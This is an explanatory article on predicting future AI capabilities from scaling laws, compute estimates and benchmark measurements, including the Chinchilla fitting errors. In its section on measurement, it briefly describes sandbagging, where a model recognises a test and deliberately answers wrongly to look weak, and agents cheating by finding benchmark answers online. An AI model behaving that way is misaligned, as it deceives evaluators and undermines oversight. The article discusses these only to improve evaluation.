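# Extrapolating the capabilities of future AI systems from studies of current models

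## What is being predicted, and from what

AI developers, the organisations that evaluate their systems and independent forecasters try to predict what future AI models will be able to do by studying current ones. They measure how performance changes with a model's size, the computation used to train it or its release date, and then extend the pattern. The practice took its present form around 2020, when researchers described regular mathematical relationships between the resources that go into a language model and how well it predicts text. Most of the work since has concerned large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.

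### Making and measuring a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size is its number of parameters.

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text, and its parameters are adjusted to give the actual next token a higher probability. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman explained that a pretrained model can generate content resembling random web pages and take on all kinds of personas. Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, aims at a narrower range of behaviour, typically that of a helpful assistant, and optimises for outputs that people find useful. Much of it now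 consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training shifts it towards the attempts that score well.

The standard measure of pretraining is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the loss is

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

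A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. If the probability were one quarter, the loss would be 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, where L is the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports losses on the company's internal computer code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. If the logarithms are natural, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model gives the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Losses are comparable only between models that are tested on the same text and split it into tokens in the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* recounts that Microsoft could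 place its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's curve, at 0.819, because OpenAI let it use the same test text and it splits text in the same way.

Most people outside the laboratories care more about what a model can do than about its loss. Evaluators measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a widely used older benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects with four options each, so guessing scores 25% on average. Task scores are easier to interpret than loss, but they leave out parts of real work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily checked answers, whereas at work the goal may shift halfway through and colleagues may disagree about whether the job was done well.

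### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A short rule gives it to a fair approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the 6 by counting operations. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which comes to 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how a change in each parameter would have altered the error. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so it adds another 4N, for a total of 6N per token.

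Take Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It has 70 billion parameters and processed 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

Training Chinchilla would take more than eighteen years on a machine that performs a million billion operations per second. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, at most about 170 times Chinchilla's total.

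The rule is approximate. For Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10²³, about an eighth below the actual budget of 5.76 × 10²³ given by Hoffmann and colleagues. The rule omits, among other things, the work of relating each token to the earlier ones in the text. In Kaplan and colleagues' count, the ratio of this omitted work to the forward pass's 2N is the length of the text divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside it). With a width of 8,192, the omitted work is 2% for texts of 2,048 tokens, but for texts of about 98,000 tokens it would equal all the work the rule includes. The rule also covers only pretraining; reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation because the model uses compute to generate its attempts. Researchers still use the rule despite these limits. *Agentic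 Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses it when explaining how to divide a budget between parameters and data.

A model's capabilities depend heavily on how its training compute is divided between parameters and tokens. Chinchilla used almost the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens, and scored 67.5% on MMLU where Gopher scored 60%. Predicting a future model's capabilities therefore requires knowing its design, its data, the split between parameters and tokens, and its post-training, as well as how much compute the developer will use.

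### Three prediction problems

Prediction is easiest when the training recipe stays fixed. A developer who has trained a family of small models by one recipe can fit a curve to their results, called a scaling law, and use it to predict the result of a larger run. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to work out how best to use Gopher's compute budget, and then trained Chinchilla to test their answer. Task scores can also be predictable under these conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) fitted curves to smaller runs and predicted the benchmark accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of two percentage points across twelve benchmarks. That is a good result, but the extrapolation was fairly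 short and the researchers controlled the models' training throughout. A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

Predicting the capabilities of a model built by a different method is harder, because the trend from earlier models may no longer apply. Each GPT model had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining. But it used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (October 2025). Developers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, and they were short of chips.

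Pretraining loss is a poor predictor of the effect of a change like this. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. It can therefore be used to forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends, but not how later training will change it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have nearly identical losses, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on a capability index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the three, 0.876, but its score of 137 is well below o3's. To predict capabilities across training recipes, a forecaster has to estimate what each change contributes by comparing generations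 of models that differ in many ways at once.

Someone forecasting the best model in the world on some future date does not know who will build it, how much compute they will have, or which methods they will have discovered by then. The usual approach is to extend the trend of the best scores over time, assuming that whatever drove past progress will continue to drive it at a similar rate. That assumption has failed at least once. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capability index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived.

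Something similar may have happened since. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the index scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself. On the central estimate, extending the older trend for a year would have predicted only about half of the gain.

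### Who needs the answers

Before a large training run, a developer has to decide how big the model should be, how much data to train it on, and whether the result will justify the cost. Mistakes are expensive because, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, developers can usually train the largest models only once. An analyst at Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 specialised chips at the start of 2025 and that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy at least 200,000 of them. Those chips would otherwise be serving customers or running experiments. The developer mostly needs a same-recipe prediction, and a forecast of loss or average performance is often enough.

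Safety teams need to know about particular abilities, and an average is of little use to them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, several developers have published frameworks that name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and deploy biological or chemical weapons. Safeguards take time to build, so teams have to predict these capabilities before they appear. It can be difficult even to tell whether a model already has one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

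Some thresholds require a company to forecast progress as well as measure it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such condition in Anthropic's policy, which applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research.

Governments want predictions for regulation, taxation and economic planning, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*. Officials have to deal with effects on jobs and harms to society, and loss is hard to translate into either. Legislation is also slow and binds every developer in a jurisdiction, so governments have more use for forecasts of when capabilities will arrive than for predictions about one company's next training run, even though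 forecasts of dates have the weakest foundations.

### Smooth loss and surprising abilities

Abilities do not rise as steadily as loss falls, which makes them harder to extrapolate. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, gave the first full statement of this problem. They argued that large models combine highly predictable general performance with specific abilities that nobody can predict. Predictable general performance makes investment in larger models less risky and so speeds up their development, but developers are unsure what they are about to release because they cannot predict its specific abilities.

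Overall performance can be predictable even when performance on a single task is not, because each task is a tiny part of everything a model might be asked to write. Performance on one task can change quickly while the total barely moves. Ganguli and colleagues' clearest example is the addition of three-digit numbers by GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. Tests of only the smaller versions would have given no reason to expect this jump. On MMLU, small versions of Gopher stayed below 30% and the full model reached 60%, but the sizes on either side of that jump differ by a factor of about forty, which is too wide a gap to show how sudden the improvement was. Ganguli and colleagues judged, from experience rather than a systematic count, that jumps occur in a minority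 of tasks but are not especially rare. Later researchers have disputed how many of these "emergent" abilities are real and how many come from the choice of scoring rule.

Some abilities go unforeseen simply because nobody thinks to test for them. To illustrate this, Ganguli and colleagues gave language models records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and asked them to predict who would reoffend, a use the researchers oppose. Accuracy rose with model size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63%, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial program for scoring defendants' risk. When the description included race, the model also wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants 2.21 times as often as for white ones, a worse ratio than COMPAS's 1.92. A better scaling law would not have helped here, because forecasters have to think of a task before they can predict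 performance on it.

Four years and several generations of models later, OpenAI describes much the same situation. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results. Mowshowitz accepts this account but doubts that it shows the lower loss caused the jump, since many other things were improving at the same time. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, but admits that he cannot name them and that OpenAI's current tests may not cover them.

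## Measuring a current model so that its score can be extrapolated

Forecasters extrapolate from test scores, which depend on how the evaluator ran the test as well as on the model. An error that is the same for every model moves the whole trend up or down but doesn't change its slope. Errors that grow or shrink from one model to the next distort the forecast more because they become part of the fitted trend. Suppose three successive models would score 40%, 50% and 60% in a fair test, but poor tools lower the newest model's score to 52%. A straight line fitted to the measured scores predicts 59% for the next model, while the true trend gives 70%.

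### Bringing out a model's best performance

Evaluators use the word elicitation for the prompts, tools and tuning that bring out the best performance a model is capable of. The effect was already large in early language models. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed the published techniques and converted each one's benefit into a compute-equivalent gain:

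CEG = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train an unaided model that performs as well as the improved one. Davidson and colleagues included Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20, and the fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Asking a model to think step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, and most of the techniques gave gains of more than 5. The estimates are rough because they were based on other researchers' results. Many of the gains were also confined to one kind of task.

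Prompt wording now matters less, at least on simple tests. According to Epoch AI, it typically has little effect on modern reasoning models' scores on multiple-choice science questions. On tasks with many steps, the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and runs it in a loop) matters more. Changing only the scaffold shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

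*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two levels. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves the gap. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool, which may explain part of the difference. Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results went against this. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that scaffolds will matter less as models improve.

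Elaborate scaffolds do not always help. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. Claude Code beat METR's scaffolds with Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of random resamplings of the data, and Codex beat them with GPT-5 in 14.5%. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found that pass rates differed by at most 8 points between three scaffolds, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of forty. Under a tight token limit, that difference in token use could affect scores.

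A measured score is usually a lower bound on ability, because someone may later find a better way to use the model. The gap between score and ability can also vary between model generations. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) found that newer models usually gain more from large token budgets, so a small fixed budget can hide some of their progress. Technical faults can also hide progress. Epoch AI found that companies hosting open models were noticeably worse at serving new models than established ones, and some returned error messages or truncated answers that counted as failures. Anthropic found that the same Claude model, with the same scaffold and tasks, succeeded more often on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when the test machines had spare resources, mainly because fewer machines crashed.

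The lower bound fails when a model gets credit it has not earned. For example, an agent with web access may find the benchmark's answers online, so METR scans its runs for cheating.

A model might also lower its own score. If it recognised a test and its training had given it some reason to look weak, it could answer wrongly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Better tools would not fix this. The shortfall might grow as models became better at telling tests from ordinary use, and would then look like a slowdown in progress. In METR's transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do further work for a user who obviously did not exist, which METR took as a sign that the model did not realise the test was automated. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and its behaviour is weak evidence about what stronger models would notice or do.

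Forecasters have to decide which quantity to extrapolate. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using the leading products to find out what the frontier can do. Switching from one to the other partway through a trend would add a jump that wasn't caused by a change in the models.

### Sampling error

Benchmarks contain a limited number of questions, so some of any score is luck. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of their kind, the standard error of the score is

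SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 200 questions and a score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 43% to 57%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

If the errors are independent, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of √(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 5.0 points. Epoch AI varied the prompt and settings for one model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant.

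Evaluators can estimate the difference between two models more precisely by comparing their answers question by question. Suppose one model scores 50% and another 55% on the same 200 questions. If the first gets 5% of the questions right that the second gets wrong, and the second gets 10% right that the first gets wrong, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points, compared with 5.0 if the two scores are treated as independent.

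Repeating a test averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the error that comes from which questions happen to be in the benchmark. The randomness can be small. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), identical reruns of four models, set to always choose the most probable token, changed only 1.2% to 2.3% of outcomes, about evenly in both directions. Starace gave each model three attempts at each of the 86 harder GAIA questions. Treating these as 258 independent results could understate the error by a factor of up to 1.7, so Starace estimated it by resampling whole questions, keeping each question's three attempts together.

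Extrapolation magnifies any remaining measurement error. For example, two models might score 45% and 55% on 200 questions, with the second trained using ten times as much compute. A straight line through the two points, with compute on a logarithmic scale, predicts 75% for a model with a hundred times the compute of the second. This prediction is 3 × 55 − 2 × 45, so independent standard errors of 3.5 points in the two scores produce a standard error of √(3² + 2²) × 3.5 ≈ 13 points. The 95% interval runs from about 50% to 100%, even if the true relationship is a straight line.

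### Scores near chance or near the maximum

On a fixed test, scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted curves of this kind to the best scores among thousands of models:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−t))

Here t rises in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. On MMLU, guessing puts the floor at 25%, and the ceiling is near 93% because, as Lee reports, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The same improvement in t then has very different effects on the score:

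| Change in t | Change in score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to −4 | 25.5% to 26.2% | 0.8 points |
| 0 to 1 | 59.0% to 74.7% | 15.7 points |
| 4 to 5 | 91.8% to 92.5% | 0.8 points |

On a test with 200 questions, the standard error would be about 3 points at the bottom of this curve and 2 points at the top. A gain of 0.8 points would be too small to distinguish from noise, so a forecaster could not tell rapid progress from none. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when it reaches this point, as MMLU has. GPT-2 scored 32.4% on it, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, but since 2024 frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and developers have stopped reporting the results. METR's task suite, which measures the length of task a model can complete, was nearly saturated by April 2026.

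The ceiling is often unknown. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions, were likely wrong. If a forecaster assumes a ceiling of 100% on such a test, models that run out of correctly marked questions will seem to have stopped improving. Zhang and colleagues found that the best score attainable with a given amount of compute stayed fairly stable over time on four of their six benchmarks, but kept rising in mathematics. A ceiling fitted to the mathematics scores of one generation of models could therefore be too low for the next.

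Poor elicitation can leave a model with a score of zero even when it can do some of the tasks, and that zero could easily be mistaken for a missing ability. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, reports that Qwen3.7-Max scored 0.0% with a neutral scaffold and 13.3% with the model developer's own scaffold.

### Leaked questions and practice for the test

Benchmark questions often end up in training data. This contamination lets a model score well by remembering answers. A developer can also raise scores without leaking any questions, by training a model on the kind of task in the test, such as multiple-choice questions in general. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) showed that this kind of training had distorted the apparent trend in language models' performance up to 2024.

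They tested 56 pretrained models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To separate the effect of a model's age from that of its compute, they fitted

A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the score from guessing and cₑ marks the compute at which scores begin to rise above chance. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Read at face value, this would be a large improvement in training methods.

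Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all the models on the same practice material before testing them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. Training only older models on this material reproduced the gap, raising their scores by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K.

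Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gap, because it depended on the question format. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when the evaluators checked which answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the same answers were listed as options A to D, the newer models led by 11 or 12 points, so they had become better at multiple-choice tests but did not necessarily know more.

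Equal practice also made the trend easier to extrapolate. With practice on 64,000 examples, a straight line against the logarithm of compute explained 95% of the variation in the older models' MMLU scores, up from 63%. Scores also rose above chance at about a twentieth of the compute needed without it. However, the adjusted score describes a model specialised for the task, which may differ from the one a developer releases. Some older models' scores jumped from chance level after practice, so a sudden gain from fine-tuning does not by itself prove that a model was sandbagging.

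Newer evidence on leaked questions is mixed. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that rewording MMLU questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. Probes for memorisation were positive on 72.5% of the questions. But Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated frontier models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. MMLU has been public since 2020, so its questions have had much longer to spread. If a trend combines old and new benchmarks, contamination may account for part of the difference in scores between them.

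### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average score does not show how consistently a model succeeds. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports tests of 13 models on paraphrased questions. Overall accuracy usually changed modestly, but individual answers often switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates above 23% in the worst cases.

If a model succeeded independently with probability p on every attempt, it would succeed k times in a row with probability pᵏ. Real failures cluster on particular tasks, so this formula can be badly wrong. *GardenBench* (2026) cites an agent that succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single run and on 25% in all eight runs. The formula would have predicted 0.6⁸, or less than 2%. Evaluators therefore have to measure consistency directly by repeating the tasks.

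*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this for tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The benchmark has 544 prompts in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related variants. The highest consistency score was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

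Questions that are saturated under one scoring rule can still be informative to a forecaster under a stricter one. Among twelve representative models, scores ranged only from 98.5% to 100% when one success in several tries was enough, but from 18.6% to 92.4% when models had to succeed consistently.

The benchmark is less suited to comparing generations of models. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five existing models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had failed it. This selection lowers those models' scores and can exaggerate the improvement in their successors. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the overall figures are a poor guide to reliability on text.

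Greater consistency can raise a model's average score even if the model gains no new abilities. McFadyen and colleagues separated consistency from ability by counting a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two independent attempts. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and solved those tasks more consistently on all but one, a medical benchmark. A forecaster who has only the average cannot tell whether a trend reflects new abilities, greater consistency, or both.

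### A checklist before fitting a curve

- Use one elicitation policy for the whole series, and record the scaffold, token budget and any practice.
- Read some of the transcripts, looking for crashes, cheating and signs that the model recognised the test.
- Calculate standard errors by question, and compare models on the same questions.
- Give little weight to scores near chance or the ceiling, and check the answer key before deciding where the ceiling is.
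- Retest on reworded or unpublished questions.
- Decide whether the forecast concerns one success, average success or success every time, and score every model that way.

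## Predicting the loss of a larger model from small training runs

The most widely used scaling law for pretraining loss comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' work on Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. A developer estimates E, A, B, α and β from small training runs. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, even a perfect model could only guess the first word of a document. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having limited training data. The exponents determine how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.34, doubling the number of parameters reduces A/N^α by 21%.

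### Running and fitting the small models

The developer first chooses a range of model sizes and token budgets that vary independently. If every model received 20 tokens per parameter, model size and token count would always rise together, and the fit could not separate their effects. Hoffmann and colleagues trained most of their model sizes for four different lengths. They also set nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes within each. At each budget, loss fell and then rose as model size increased, because models that were too small lacked capacity and those that were too large used up the budget before they had seen enough text.

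The developer then needs to tune each run's hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text the model processes between updates). The formula is meant to describe the best loss attainable with N parameters and D tokens, so a badly tuned run adds a data point whose loss is too high. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and Hoffmann and colleagues found clearly higher losses when they planned this decline for a run more than 25% longer than the real one.

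A computer then searches for the five constants that bring the logarithms of predicted losses closest to those of measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues used a measure of error that limits the influence of outliers, and repeated the search from many starting values in case one search settled on a poor solution.

Before trusting the curve, the developer should fit it without the largest runs and check how well it predicts their loss. The held-out runs should use more compute than the fitted runs by about the same factor as the larger model will exceed the small runs, because a curve that is accurate at five times the compute can still be wrong at five hundred times.

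### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / (70 × 10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the compute, the developer could multiply both the parameters and the tokens by √10, or about 3.2. The parameter term would fall to 0.056 and the data term to 0.118, giving a loss of about 1.86.

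These constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the same formula to them. The resulting constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
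| Parameter term for Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term for Chinchilla | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| With 10 times the compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| With 1,000 times the compute | 1.78 | 1.86 |

Part of the discrepancy came from rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded value of β was 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 adds about 0.02 to Chinchilla's predicted loss, because the formula raises a number in the trillions to that power. A larger part arose because their fitting program stopped before it reached the best solution, as they later confirmed. The program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the remaining improvements small enough to fall below its stopping threshold.

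The same fault made the results look far too precise. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but the original study probably had fewer than 500. In the corrected fit, the standard error of E is 0.03, more than half the improvement the formula predicts from ten times the compute.

### Dividing compute between parameters and data

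The formula also shows how to spend a fixed compute budget. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer who chooses N has also fixed D at C/(6N), and the loss becomes

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying through by N gives

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. If one of the two helped more, the developer could gain by moving compute towards it. Solving for the best N and D gives

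N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Putting these back into the loss formula makes both terms shrink at the same rate as compute grows, so the reducible loss (the part above E) follows a power law:

L − E = k × C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

Here k is a constant. With the corrected constants, γ is about 0.178, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the corrected constants give an optimum of about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to the real model. The original constants gave a much smaller model, with about 70 tokens per parameter. This had been puzzling because Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods, which estimated the best model size directly from the training runs, gave about 20.

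*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives how this ratio changes with the budget:

D/N ∝ C^((α−β)/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every scale. The corrected values are nearly equal, but small errors in them lead to larger errors in the ratio over a long extrapolation. For budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit.

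Developers often depart from the best ratio on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a given training budget. A smaller model trained on far more text costs less to run. The formula in N and D can still estimate such a model's loss, but the power law in compute would underestimate it, because it describes only models trained at the best ratio.

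### Why two studies disagreed about the split

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had instead found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for the tokens. With a thousand times the compute, a developer following them would use about 155 times as many parameters and 6.5 times as many tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, both near 0.5, imply about 32 times as many of each. The earlier advice influenced models such as GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG, which were all trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two recommendations by training one model according to each, using 10²¹ operations per model. Their 2.8-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss than the 4.7-billion-parameter model that followed Kaplan and colleagues.

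They suspected that the learning rate was to blame. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models and read off losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

Later work found that this mattered little. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older method and then changed one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for the best model size moved as follows:

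| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate decline to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88 before they adjusted it for a batch size that was too large for small models. Leaving out the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for each token, understates compute by about 10% for the largest models in the study and about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues also gave every model the same 3,000-step warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises gradually. Many small models would have reached their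 best stopping point before it ended, so they appeared to need more tokens than they did, and the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it really did. The final row reaches 0.50 without any decline in the learning rate, so the schedule cannot have been the main cause.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan and colleagues had left embeddings, the parameters that represent each token in the model's vocabulary, out of their parameter counts. Pearce and Song estimated that embeddings roughly double the size of a model with 10 million other parameters, but add only about 1% to one with 10 billion. When they removed the embeddings from the count in the Chinchilla formula and simulated models as small as those in the 2020 study, the exponent rose from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78.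 They also trained five tiny models, and got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

The studies disagreed about the shape of the loss curve too. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law without an irreducible loss, in which the whole loss L fell roughly as C^(−0.05). According to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly every study that leaves out the irreducible loss gets an exponent of about 0.05. The exponents 0.05 and 0.178 disagree less than they appear to, because the first describes the whole loss and the second only the reducible part. When Pearce and Song fitted a curve without an irreducible loss to simulated small models, they got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069.

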